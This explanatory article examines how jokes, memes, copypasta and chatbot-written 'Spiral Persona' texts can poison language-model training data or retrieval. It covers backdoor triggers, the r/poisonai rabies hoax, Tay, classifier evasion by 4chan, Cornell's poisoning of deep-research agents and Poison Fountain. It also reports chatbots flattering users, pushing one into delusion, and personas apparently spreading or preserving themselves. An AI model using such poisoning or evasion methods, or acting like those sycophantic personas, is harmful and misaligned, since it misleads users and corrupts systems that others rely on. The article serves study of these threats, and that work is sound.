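# Memes, songs and jokes as carriers of poisoned AI training data

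## How people can carry poison into training data

Data poisoning means planting material in an AI model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely from text that developers collect from the public web, so anyone who can post there has some chance of influencing them. Security researchers usually study attackers who post the planted text themselves or use software to post it. But people can also spread a text because they like it or agree with it, as they do with a joke, a song lyric, a protest slogan or a paragraph pasted from forum to forum. Poison that reaches many pages this way is called human-spread poison, while poison posted by automated accounts or machine-run websites is called bot-spread poison.

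### How a language model learns from web text

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and code that uses them to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model has to supply the next word, and early in training its guesses are close to random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the word which really came next becomes more likely, then moves on to more text. After a great many such adjustments the model gives sensible odds to "right", "around" and "back". (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.)

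Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. An encyclopedia entry and a prank adjust the weights in the same way, and if the prank is the only thing anyone has written on its subject, the model has no other source to learn from. Neural networks tend to memorise training data, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), which helps explain why attackers can sometimes reconstruct pieces of it. OpenAI's description of a model as keeping only the adjusted weights, and no copies of the sentences it learned from, is therefore a little too simple. Either way, a posted text can still influence a model after the page is gone.

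Training happens in two phases. In pretraining, by far the larger phase, the model learns to predict text using the training corpus, the whole body of collected text. OpenAI says its sources may include public forums, blogs and posts, as well as material from partner companies, users and human trainers. It also makes increasing use of text that its own models generate. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. In the method NIST outlines, developers first train the model on a small set of ideal answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers use the second model's scores to reward the first model for answers that people would prefer.

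Outsiders can reach pretraining data more easily than post-training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats pretraining as open to anyone who puts content on the web, and later stages as closed to ordinary web users. NIST is more cautious about treating later stages as closed, because developers may gather example instructions and preference ratings from large numbers of people. *I'm worried about adversarial training data*, a blog post from about 2023, raised a related concern that volunteers edit and share post-training datasets with little record of where the contents came from. Pretraining is still the obvious route for a joke or song that circulates in public.

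Post-training can then weaken the poison's effect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text mixed with passages that favoured one company over a rival, then post-trained them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far larger, so this trend is at best weak evidence of how they would behave.

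### Payload, trigger and backdoor

NIST defines poisoning broadly, as an attack during the training stage. It dates the first known example to 2006, when the target was a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Poison differs from ordinary bad data in its purpose, a distinction that *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) also makes. An urban legend that a million people repeat may well mislead a model, but it is not poison unless someone planted it to do so.

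Suppose someone writes a limerick about Lower Wobbleton, a fictional village where the church clock runs on custard. Readers enjoy it and repeat it, and the writer hopes that future chatbots will describe the custard clock as fact. The claim about the clock is the payload, the part of the text meant to change the model. The rhyme and silliness are meant to make people share it. "Payload" comes from computer security, and *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) uses it for poisoning content inside an otherwise ordinary training text, by analogy with a computer virus. If people start saying that the clock runs on gravy, the limerick is still spreading but no longer carries the payload.

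A backdoor is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular word or phrase, the trigger, is present. *ToxScreen* (2026), a test of methods for detecting poisoned models, defines it similarly. This makes a backdoor narrower than a false claim such as the custard clock, which a model repeats to everyone. For example, a model with a backdoor might answer normally until a question mentions the village of Lower Wobbleton, and then reply only in limericks. Ordinary testing could easily miss this, since few testers would think to type the village's name. A backdoor also doesn't need a large share of the training data. In the experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to create a simple one.

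### Training and retrieval

Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. The system finds some pages and gives the model their text along with the user's question, and the model writes a reply from both. This process, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's weights. NIST therefore distinguishes attackers who control some of the training data from attackers who control a web page or document that a system processes during use.

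AI companies use separate crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, for training and for search. At OpenAI, GPTBot gathers pages that may be used for training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for search answers, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request calls for it. Anthropic divides the work the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. But if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one false page could affect a chatbot's current answers and also enter the training data of a later model.

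Discussions of poisoning often confuse training a model on a false page with retrieving that page through search. In February 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quoted a journalist who had spent 20 minutes on a fictitious article ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with the journalist in first place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking, though Claude was not. Despite the post's title, the speed suggests retrieval, because developers do not collect a page, filter it, train a model on it and release that model in a day. The stunt is good evidence that search-based systems will rely on a single page when nobody else has covered the subject, but it is not evidence that any model was trained on the article.

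Speed is a less reliable clue when a system keeps learning after its release. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and hostile users got it to post abuse within hours. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. NIST counts Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack, which means the users changed what the system had learned.

The remedy also depends on whether a chatbot found a false claim through web search or learned it in training. If a search provider drops a false page from its results, the false answer usually disappears too. A model that learned the claim in training can keep repeating it after every copy is gone from the web, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison from pretraining data may mean training the model again from scratch. A wrong answer from a chatbot with web access is weak evidence of poisoned training data,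 because the answer may have come from a search. The evidence would be stronger if the model gave the same answer with web access switched off, its training data ran past the date of the text, and an older model did not give that answer.

### From the first copy to the model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, by what means and with what limits. For poison spread by people, it has four parties. A designer writes a text that contains a payload. People called carriers repeat the text on pages they choose. Crawlers collect some of those pages, and a developer trains a model on some of what they collect.

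The closest published work is about bots. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the web as any visitor can, but has no access to the developer's code, data or weights and doesn't know which pages a crawler will fetch. They call this attacker's influence "indirect and probabilistic". Site owners decide whether outsiders can add text to a page. Whoever runs the crawler decides what to fetch and how to convert it to plain text, and the developer decides what to filter out. The planted text has to get through every stage, and the attacker directly controls almost none of them. Site owners can also block training crawlers altogether. Anthropic already obeyed site rules that name its crawler, and on October 30, 2026 it began to recognise a general signal that sites can use to refuse AI training.

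An attacker who relies on people to spread a text controls the first version and very little after that. People shorten, misremember, translate and improve the text, and one of them may cut the payload because it is the dullest line. The attacker also can't decide how far the text spreads, or when. If a joke peaks just after a developer has finished collecting data, many of the copies may have disappeared by the next collection. The attacker can't recall a version that has gone wrong, whereas the operator of a botnet, a group of automated accounts under one person's command, can change the wording everywhere at once and post again next month. The advantage of human spread is that real people post the copies from ordinary accounts, in unscripted conversations.

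How much of the original survives copying depends partly on its form. Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene* as a cultural counterpart to the gene, meaning a unit of culture that people pass on by imitation. On the internet, the word covers any joke, image format, phrase or tune that people copy and alter. A copypasta is a block of text that people copy and paste from post to post, often with small changes. Pasting preserves wording, so a payload in a copypasta has a fair chance of surviving intact. With looser memes, people may copy only a pattern and fill it with new words. A song enters a text corpus when somebody types out the lyrics, though OpenAI says it may also train on audio, images and video.

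### Three kinds of carrier

Some carriers repeat a text without knowing its purpose, some know the purpose and join in for fun, and some repeat it to support a cause. The table compares them with the two kinds of people whose posts a designer can direct.

| Who posts | Knows the purpose? | Why the text goes up | Who decides the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware carrier | No | It is funny, useful or moving | Each carrier |
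| Carrier joining for fun | Yes | The prank is enjoyable | Each carrier |
| Committed carrier | Yes | It serves a cause | Each carrier, perhaps following a campaign |
| Paid poster | Sometimes | Money | The client |
| Bot | Does not apply | A program runs | The operator |

Unaware carriers don't know they are part of an attack. Somebody who posts the Lower Wobbleton limerick under a photograph of a clock is just telling a joke, so they have no reason to suspect the payload or to keep it intact. A paid poster, by contrast, works from a client's instructions and can make sure the important claim appears every time, and a bot repeats whatever its operator supplies.

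People who join in for fun know that a machine may be reading, and that attracts them. They include the users who baited Tay and many members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum with 45,000 subscribers according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* connects the forum with a false answer, but that answer came from a search tool, and so from retrieval rather than training. Pranksters work for free and invent new variations without being asked, but they get bored. A bot continues until its operator or the platform stops it, and a paid poster continues until the money runs out.

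Committed carriers should be the most persistent of the three, since they want the poison to work. Many artists and writers object to companies training models on their work without consent, and some have turned to sabotage. But in the best available count, poisoning was rare. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) drew on posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI that users discussed or reported taking, of which only 4.6% involved data poisoning. Cloaking, which alters images so that models learn the wrong things from them, was much more common.

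The same researchers traced the output of three anti-AI tools. They found some of it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on, and one page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Finding a page in a dataset does not prove that any model changed. Software wrote those pages and served them to crawlers, so they count as poison spread by bots, even though volunteers with a cause ran the tools. This evidence suggests that people committed to a cause more often install a tool than recite a text.

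Paid posters can look like any of these people. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling peptides had spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers so that AI search products would pick up their posts. This was another attempt to influence retrieval. Troll farms, organisations that produce false posts in bulk, do similar work on a larger scale. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* adds that models may take in even more of this material than people do, because models don't get bored by repetition.

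The categories describe acts of posting better than they describe people. One copypasta can pass from a campaigner to a prankster to someone who just finds it funny, and a bot may pick it up at any point. Some copies fit none of the three kinds. For example, a critic may reprint a planted text to warn others about it, but a crawler collects the reprint like any other page.

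## Jokes and protests that have reached AI systems

People were playing tricks on search engines and chatbots long before ChatGPT, and many of the tricks worked. Most changed what a system looked up or repeated without affecting its training. Among the best-known cases, Microsoft's Tay is the most likely example of the public changing what a working system had learned, but the evidence is incomplete.

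### r/poisonai and the rabies story

The forum r/poisonai opened on Reddit in January 2026. Its members write absurd claims in the tone of a news report or helpful advice. Examples in Tom's Guide include a video game that has sold out until 2030 and a ruling by US regulators that a vanilla soy latte is legally three-bean soup. People who reply pretend that every claim is true. The members hope that AI companies will collect the posts and that chatbots will repeat them. In August, *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) put the forum's membership at 46,000. Reddit had not shut it down.

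The members' favourite invention was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Dozens of posts mourned him, and somebody added a fake tribute from President Trump. Later posts claimed that Vance had bitten Trump, after the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised that the bite would confer superpowers, and that Trump had died on June 7, 2026. None of this happened. Gray quotes a version that few people would mistake for news, in which Kennedy's medical authority is an article he wrote at 14, in red crayon, on a Waffle House colouring sheet, and Vance has died aged 205.

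A website called WKNA49, which looked like the site of a local broadcaster in West Virginia, then published the story as a real report. Tom's Guide took it for an official news channel, but Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) calls it a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI. Although people invented the story, AI may well have written the page that misled DuckDuckGo's AI. That page was much more sober than the original and described the crayon article, for instance, as "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". The rewrite toned down a detail that gave the joke away but kept the false claim, so the story looked more like ordinary news.

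The search engine DuckDuckGo shows short AI-written answers, called Search Assist, above some of its results. In June 2026 one of these answers was that Trump had died of rabies on June 7, with the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report cited as sources. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, and it did not mention Trump. A reader who saw a national broadcaster cited could easily have assumed that its report confirmed the WKNA49 article.

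The technology site Futurism reported the answer, and other outlets picked it up on June 25. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", according to the AI Incident Database. The company corrected the answer and planned updates to the feature. Dellinger (2026) pointed out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that the timing was awkward, because DuckDuckGo had launched a browser extension that month to promote its search engine without AI.

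The wording of the question probably helped the joke work. A screenshot of the answer shows that somebody typed "when did trump die of rabies". Hardly any accurate page discusses that subject, so a search for it would bring up the false article. Gray writes that the answer also appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. If so, the failure was more serious, because many pages report on what a living president is doing.

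Gray calls the episode a synchronised attack, which makes it sound more organised than it was. Members shared an aim, but they just kept adding to a running joke. Nobody outside WKNA49 can say what its operator knew, or whether any person there read the story before it went up.

### Why the rabies answer came from retrieval

Search Assist almost certainly found the story on the web while answering, though some accounts of the episode suggest that the story had entered a model's training. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, blames "poisoned training or input data". An AI system generated that text, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. Gray also wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had absorbed the story.

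The best evidence is how the feature works. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content, writes a brief answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* also lists DuckDuckGo's AI answers among the systems that search the web and cite pages. It warns that these systems sometimes make up sources, so a citation alone doesn't prove where an answer came from. In this case, though, the cited article existed and told the same story, including the invented details about Kennedy.

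The dates also suggest that the models did not learn the story in training. Only 18 days separated the supposed death from the press reports about the answer. Dellinger lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools as Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Mistral Small 3 from Mistral, and GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. The Anthropic and Mistral models and gpt-oss-120b came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed, so they cannot have learned the story in their original training. For either GPT-5.4 model to have learned it, OpenAI would have had to collect the article, train a new version on it and supply that version to DuckDuckGo within those 18 days.

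DuckDuckGo also corrected the answer, although it had not trained any of these models. The correction is weaker evidence than the citation or the dates, because a company can filter out a false answer that a model has learned. Some members of r/poisonai also complained that chatbots kept saying Vance was alive and calling the story of his death satire. Although these complaints were part of the joke, they suggest that the chatbots those members tried had not learned the story as fact.

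One article could outweigh everything a model had learned about a sitting president because search-based chatbots seem to give text they look up precedence over what the model learned in training. A reader who commented on *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier's post about the hot-dog stunt, reported seeing this after trying something similar with the free chatbots on DuckDuckGo. This is only an anecdote, but search-based systems have to work roughly this way to report anything that happened after training ended.

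Posts on r/poisonai may still affect training later, since AI companies license Reddit's content and a developer could train a model on it. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told Gray that poisoning attacks were "pretty effective" and did not require much published material. The rabies answer supports that view for search, where a single page was enough, but it is little evidence about training. Fordyce also thought that AI companies would tolerate some poison because Reddit supplies so much else, such as grammar, vocabulary and jargon. That seems right, since even a post about three-bean soup contains casual written English, and a developer who does not want such posts can exclude r/poisonai, which is easy to identify by its name.

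### Glue on pizza and the London steakhouse

A joke can get into an AI system's answers without anyone intending it. In 2024 a user asked Google how to make cheese stick to pizza, and its AI-written answer suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to a comment that the Reddit user Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. Nobody was writing for such chatbots in 2013. The comment was not poison, because it had no payload and its author was not attacking anything, although 404 Media wrote that people's random posts were poisoning Google's AI.

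The glue answer closely followed one obscure Reddit comment, as one would expect from a system that had just looked it up. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) also treats the incident as a failure of web search. The $60 million in the headline is what Google pays Reddit each year for access to its content. It is reasonable to suspect training because the comment could also have reached Google's models through that deal. A model can memorise a rare sentence in training, but the glue answer can be explained without this.

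After screenshots of Google's answer went viral, journalists and ordinary users repeated the glue advice on many pages, mostly to laugh at it. A developer who collected web text for a later model, after 2024, would have found far more copies of the joke than existed before Google's mistake, though many of them came with an explanation that it was a joke. The rabies story spread the same way in June 2026, when every outlet that debunked it also had to repeat it.

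Also in 2024, users of Reddit's London forum began to praise Angus Steakhouse, a restaurant chain that The Independent describes as "bang-average", as a local favourite that Londoners wanted to keep to themselves. Gizmodo quotes Christian Calgie, the Daily Express reporter who spotted the trend, as saying that the posters hoped AI scrapers would recommend the chain, so that tourists and influencers would stay away from better places. The posters knew the purpose and took part for fun, and perhaps also out of real irritation at the queues.

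Unlike in the rabies story, the false recommendation in the steakhouse joke is the joke itself, so anyone who repeats the joke also repeats the payload. The limerick about Lower Wobbleton can still amuse people without its custard clock, but a post that doesn't praise the steakhouse is no longer part of the prank. People can also write the praise in their own words without weakening it. Since satisfied customers might write the same thing, a moderator would have trouble telling them from the pranksters.

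Gizmodo described the campaign as an attempt to influence Google's AI-generated search results. It could succeed without any model learning about the restaurant, because a search-based system only had to find the posts. Such a system had already repeated the glue comment, a Reddit joke whose author had not meant it to reach an AI system. Intent mattered less than whether the search found the text and the text looked like an answer to the question.

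### How little text can sway a research agent

In 2026, Zhang and two colleagues at Cornell measured how often search-based systems repeat what a stranger has written, which single cases like these don't show. They tested deep-research agents, programs that turn a user's question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. The tests used 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, antivirus software and restaurants. Pages written by users, on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, made up 17% to 23% of what three openly available agents retrieved.

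The researchers then added text promoting things such as an invented restaurant to pages that the agents found. As few as 13 words on one page could be enough to get the item mentioned in a report. When the search returned the altered text to an agent, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the promoted item. In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit discussions in which no more than 4% of the text was planted, and 30% to 53% of the reports still mentioned the item.

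These rates apply only when the altered page comes up in the search, which happened in 57% to 76% of runs. The overall rate is the chance that the page comes up multiplied by the chance that the report then mentions the planted name. Multiplying the two low figures and then the two high ones gives a rough range of 22% to 39%, which is lower than the headline figure but still a lot for 13 words. In another test, on 460 risky questions about medical supplements, one altered page led agents to recommend a fake compound about 10% of the time.

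The researchers considered it unethical to put poisoned text on the live web, so they posted nothing on Reddit and instead changed the search results before the agent received them, as 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* also reports. The figures therefore don't account for the chance that a moderator would delete a planted comment or that other users would vote it down. The same ethical concern kept the team from running the full test on OpenAI's and Google's commercial agents. They could only count what those agents cited, and found that 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research led to pages written by users. The study is about retrieval and doesn't estimate what 13 words would do in a training corpus.

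The planted texts also made believable claims, such as the existence of an invented restaurant in Austin, Texas. The study therefore doesn't show that agents would repeat an absurd claim, such as a president dying from his deputy's bite, at the same rate. The glue and rabies answers show that AI systems can repeat absurd claims, and the rabies joke had first passed through a site that made it look like news.

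Running many searches protected the agents less than one might expect, because different searches often led to the same few pages. Zhang told 404 Media that the agents treated a random Reddit comment and a government website as almost equally credible. When Zhang and colleagues left user-written pages out of the search results, the attack stopped working but the reports got worse. Many Reddit users like to joke, but the site is useful to these systems because ordinary people discuss everyday problems there.

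Like Londoners who praise a steakhouse to influence chatbots' answers, companies post praise for their own products where a search will find it. Fordyce told Gray that poisoning works much like what marketers call AI engine optimisation, which means writing web content so that chatbots will mention a brand. After press coverage of an early version of the Cornell study, the moderators of a forum on medical supplements realised that they were already a target and changed their rules.

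### Google bombs, Tay and the 4chan campaign

Internet users first learned to manipulate search engines with jokes and protests. Google ranked pages partly by the words people used to link to them. If enough site owners linked to a page with the same phrase, Google would show that page in searches for the phrase, even if the page did not contain it. The blogger Adam Mathes named the practice "Google bombing" in 2001, when he used it to tease a friend. The most famous example began in 2003, when bloggers made searches for "miserable failure" lead to the official White House biography of President George W. Bush.

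The people who took part in Google bombs knew what their links were for. Some joined in for political reasons and others because it was funny. They had to use the agreed phrase, because a link with a synonym would not have helped. Links also stay in place after the people who made them have moved on, and the Bush bomb was still working more than three years later. In January 2007 Google announced a change to the way it analysed links, which stopped many of the bombs from working. The bombs had altered the data Google used to rank pages, but no language model learned anything from them. The closest modern equivalent is an attack on retrieval, because search rankings affect which pages a chatbot reads.

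Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with Twitter users. In March 2016, people bombarded it with racist and sexist messages, and some of them had organised on the anonymous message board 4chan. Microsoft said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay.

Some of Tay's worst posts were copies of what a user had just typed, because the chatbot would repeat a sentence on request. This required no learning. Tay also produced offensive replies without being told what to say, which is consistent with its having learned from earlier conversations, but Microsoft did not say in its public apology how much of the abuse came from each. NIST's description of Tay as a poisoning attack is therefore reasonable for part of what happened. Tay's attackers could see within minutes whether their efforts were working and adjust them, which nobody can do with a modern pretrained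 model.

In September 2016 Jigsaw, a technology group within Google's parent company, presented Conversation AI, software meant to recognise abusive comments. In response, 4chan users began to replace slurs for ethnic and religious groups with the names of technology companies and products, including Google, Skype and Yahoo. They wanted to force moderators either to allow the new words, which would let the abuse through, or to block them, which would also block people discussing a search engine or a video call.

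Changing words to get past a finished classifier is called evasion, and it leaves the classifier unchanged. The campaign would have counted as poisoning only if the developers had trained their software on the altered posts. Jigsaw's early training data came from reader comments at the *New York Times* and discussions among Wikipedia editors, so there was no obvious way for posts on 4chan and Twitter to enter it. Even if Jigsaw had collected those posts, reviewers who recognised the code would have marked them as abusive, and the software might have learned to recognise the code too. The campaign's clearest effect was that some users kept using the substitute words as slurs.

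### Poison Fountain

By 2026 some opponents of AI were targeting training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published that August, describes a movement whose members hope to feed future models so much bad material that people stop relying on them. Members of r/poisonai share that hope, but their jokes are also meant to entertain. Poison Fountain, which began in early January 2026, is purely sabotage.

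Members of the Poison Fountain project work for major US AI companies, according to an unnamed source who spoke to the technology site *The Register* (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). In its statement, the group agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of code. The code contains logic errors and other bugs, which the group expects to harm any model trained on it.

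The project is a hybrid of human-spread and bot-spread poison. Volunteers lend their websites, but they don't write the material or pass it on in their own words, and an unlimited supply has to come from a program. This avoids some of the problems of a meme, since nobody will cut the payload and production doesn't depend on anyone staying interested. Faulty code has no appeal of its own, though. People who have never thought about AI might share a joke about a rabid vice president, but only a supporter has a reason to link to an endless list of programming errors, so the project can spread only as far as its volunteers' websites.

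Landymore's report is good evidence of the group's aims and plans, but not of an effect on any model. A week after the launch, it was too early to know how many site owners would join or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. The anti-AI pages that turned up in Common Crawl show that material from volunteers' websites can reach that dataset. To show an effect on a model, researchers would have to compare two models that differed only in whether their training data included the faulty code.

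The experiment in which 250 documents created a backdoor doesn't show whether Poison Fountain can work either, because little in the rest of the training data taught the model a different response to the trigger. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse in general, so its faulty code has to compete with a huge amount of working code. Developers can also test code automatically, which they can't do with a story about a steakhouse. General damage would probably take far more material than a narrow backdoor, although the organisers promise an endless supply, which suggests they expected this.

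The table compares the cases by who spread the material and whether it altered training.

| Case | Who spread it | Did they mean to affect a machine? | How it got in | Did it alter training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google bombing, from 2001 | Bloggers and other site owners | Yes | Links that Google used to rank pages | No, it changed search rankings |
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users, some organised on 4chan | Yes | Conversations with the chatbot | Probably in part, though some abuse was repetition |
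| Company names for slurs, 2016 | 4chan users | Yes | Posts meant to confuse moderation software | Unlikely, since the training data came from elsewhere |
| Glue on pizza, 2024 | One Reddit user, 11 years earlier | No | Retrieval, very probably | No sign of it in the answer |
| London steakhouse, 2024 | Reddit users in London | Yes | Posts aimed at AI search results | Not needed for the prank to work |
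| Rabies story, 2026 | r/poisonai members, then a fake news site | Yes for the members, unclear for the site | Retrieval | No, it changed a search answer |
| Cornell experiments, 2026 | Researchers, in simulation | Yes | Retrieval | No |
| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Volunteer site owners | Yes | Links meant for training crawlers | Intended, but unknown at launch |

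## Chatbot-written texts that users post for future models

Some people post text for future models out of sympathy with a chatbot, which usually writes the text, whereas Poison Fountain's volunteers want to make AI models worse. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the software engineer Adele Lopez (2025) described chatbot characters that kept returning to spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. From the spring of 2025, users published these characters' writings across Reddit and on personal websites. She called the characters Spiral Personas and their loose set of mystical ideas Spiralism. A persona is the character a chatbot plays in a conversation, and it can change while the model's weights stay the same.

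Users posted three main kinds of text. Manifestos were long treatises on Spiralist themes, and Lopez writes that many were explicitly meant to get Spiralism into the training data of the next generation of models. Seeds were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Spores were archives describing one persona, so that a user could revive it in a new chat or on another company's model. Seeds and spores work as soon as somebody pastes them into a chatbot, without a model having to be trained on them.

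### How Lopez collected the cases

Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other sites by hand. The post gives no total. In the comments, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases on Reddit and guessed that the real number was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The guess allows for unsearched Reddit forums and similar groups on Discord, Facebook and X, but it was not based on a systematic sample.

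One person decided what counted as a case, and nobody else checked. The method also favours people who post a lot, because it can't find anyone who kept a persona private. Lopez saw few full transcripts and agreed with a commenter that interviews would help. The account is therefore much better evidence of what people posted than of how their conversations led them to post it. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* repeats *Rolling Stone*'s report that many users were "working in tandem" to spread such ideas on Reddit and Discord. This supports Lopez's general picture but doesn't confirm the numbers.

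Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025, a few in the following months and a sudden rise at the start of April. The great majority began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, and Lopez mainly suspects that an update to the model on March 27 caused the rise. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although the company restored it within days after users protested.

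### From a conversation to a new adopter

In a typical case, a user talks with ChatGPT until it describes itself as awake. Some users start with a seed prompt they found online. The user then introduces the persona on Reddit, with a short personal note above a long text by the chatbot, and later posts manifestos and new seeds. Moderators of ordinary forums tend to delete these posts, so users set up their own forums, where the posts stay up. A reader who pastes a seed into another chatbot can start the process again. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5, about half the attempts produced a similar persona.

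These users are committed to spreading the texts, but they don't have to preserve anyone's wording, because each user's chatbot writes new text on the same themes. It is also unclear how much a seed passes on. One commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they were already capable of. On that view, a seed contains very little and the model supplies the rest. Lopez noticed that some users who found "their" insights in other people's posts were upset and assumed the insights had been stolen, which suggests that chatbots were producing similar texts independently.

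Authorship is the hardest thing to establish from public posts. Lopez judged from the style that chatbots had written most of the text, but a reader can't tell whether the chatbot or the user first proposed writing it. One commenter described such an episode, which lasted from April to late June 2025. This user had told the chatbot to condense its persona into a short text because a full transcript took up too much space, and then used the text to open new chats. Someone who saw that text on Reddit might have thought the persona was trying to preserve itself.

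Chatbots can also push users toward delusional beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the conversations themselves, which Lopez could rarely see. In one, a user who believed in AI sentience brought up articles and friends' accounts that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered a suppressed truth. The study doesn't establish whether the user or the chatbot first thinks of writing for future models.

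### Parasites, altruism and flattery

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs, while getting the user to spread it. The blogger nostalgebraist replied in the comments that the users' beliefs explained their behaviour well enough, since people who think a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post on its behalf out of misguided altruism. Lopez agreed that most users had ordinary motives such as altruism and curiosity, but added that chatbots had inflated their sense of importance and that a persona can be parasitic even when the user spreads it willingly.

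A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, treats the pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom, so a persona could be sincerely kind while the pattern harms users as it spreads. In biology, a parasite that needs its host for a long time usually does better by causing little harm. A persona that spreads through training data needs a user only until the manifesto is online, so the essay predicts that harm to users will limit this route the least. Neither the chatbot nor the user has to plan this spread, because developers may collect chatbot text from the web anyway.

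The argument is weakest for training data. Evolution needs many generations, and developers release new models months apart, after filtering the data. The essay acknowledges that feedback through training is slow. Its clearest prediction was that distinct strains would appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. A phenomenon that still looked uniform by then would be evidence against strong selection. According to one commenter, new cases stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If that is right, the strains had little chance to develop, and the texts depended heavily on one model.

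*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous critique, disputes Lopez's view that the persona, rather than the model, is the agent, because models other than GPT-4o could keep a Spiral Persona going but rarely started one. The critic concludes that a model's training determines which characters come easily to it, and the conversation then selects among them. This explanation fits the dates better than a persona with plans of its own, since the sudden rise in Spiral Personas came almost a year after GPT-4o's release.

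The commenter who linked the decline to GPT-4o also offered a simpler explanation, which is that models learn plenty of vaguely spiritual prose from the web, some users find it gripping, and training that rewards users' approval encourages more of it. Figures from Anthropic, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, fit this account. The company found sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear, in 9% of conversations in which users sought personal guidance from Claude, and in 38% of conversations about spirituality. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that a sycophantic chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user confident in a false belief.

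Flattery explains the conversations and Lopez's finding that an interest in mysticism was among the strongest predictors of who was affected. Flattery alone doesn't explain why people spent months posting manifestos, but the altruism that nostalgebraist described does. Together, flattery and altruism explain most of what Lopez saw, with no need for the texts to evolve or for a persona to make plans.

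### Whether later models absorbed the texts

Similar writing from several models is poor evidence that any of them learned it from the posts. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, they gradually began discussing consciousness and spiritual unity. That model's training data ended in March 2025, before the posts became widespread. One of Lopez's commenters cited a passage from September 2023 in which Meta's Llama 2 interrupted a story to describe what generating text was like.

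*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread between AI agents, reports the same themes. The ideas spread through messages and saved files, so no model's weights changed. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to write texts that would persuade agents to pass an idea on. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the texts, and in 53% after the researchers removed wording from the request that might have suggested those themes. Other models behaved similarly, though Llama 3.3 was a notable exception.

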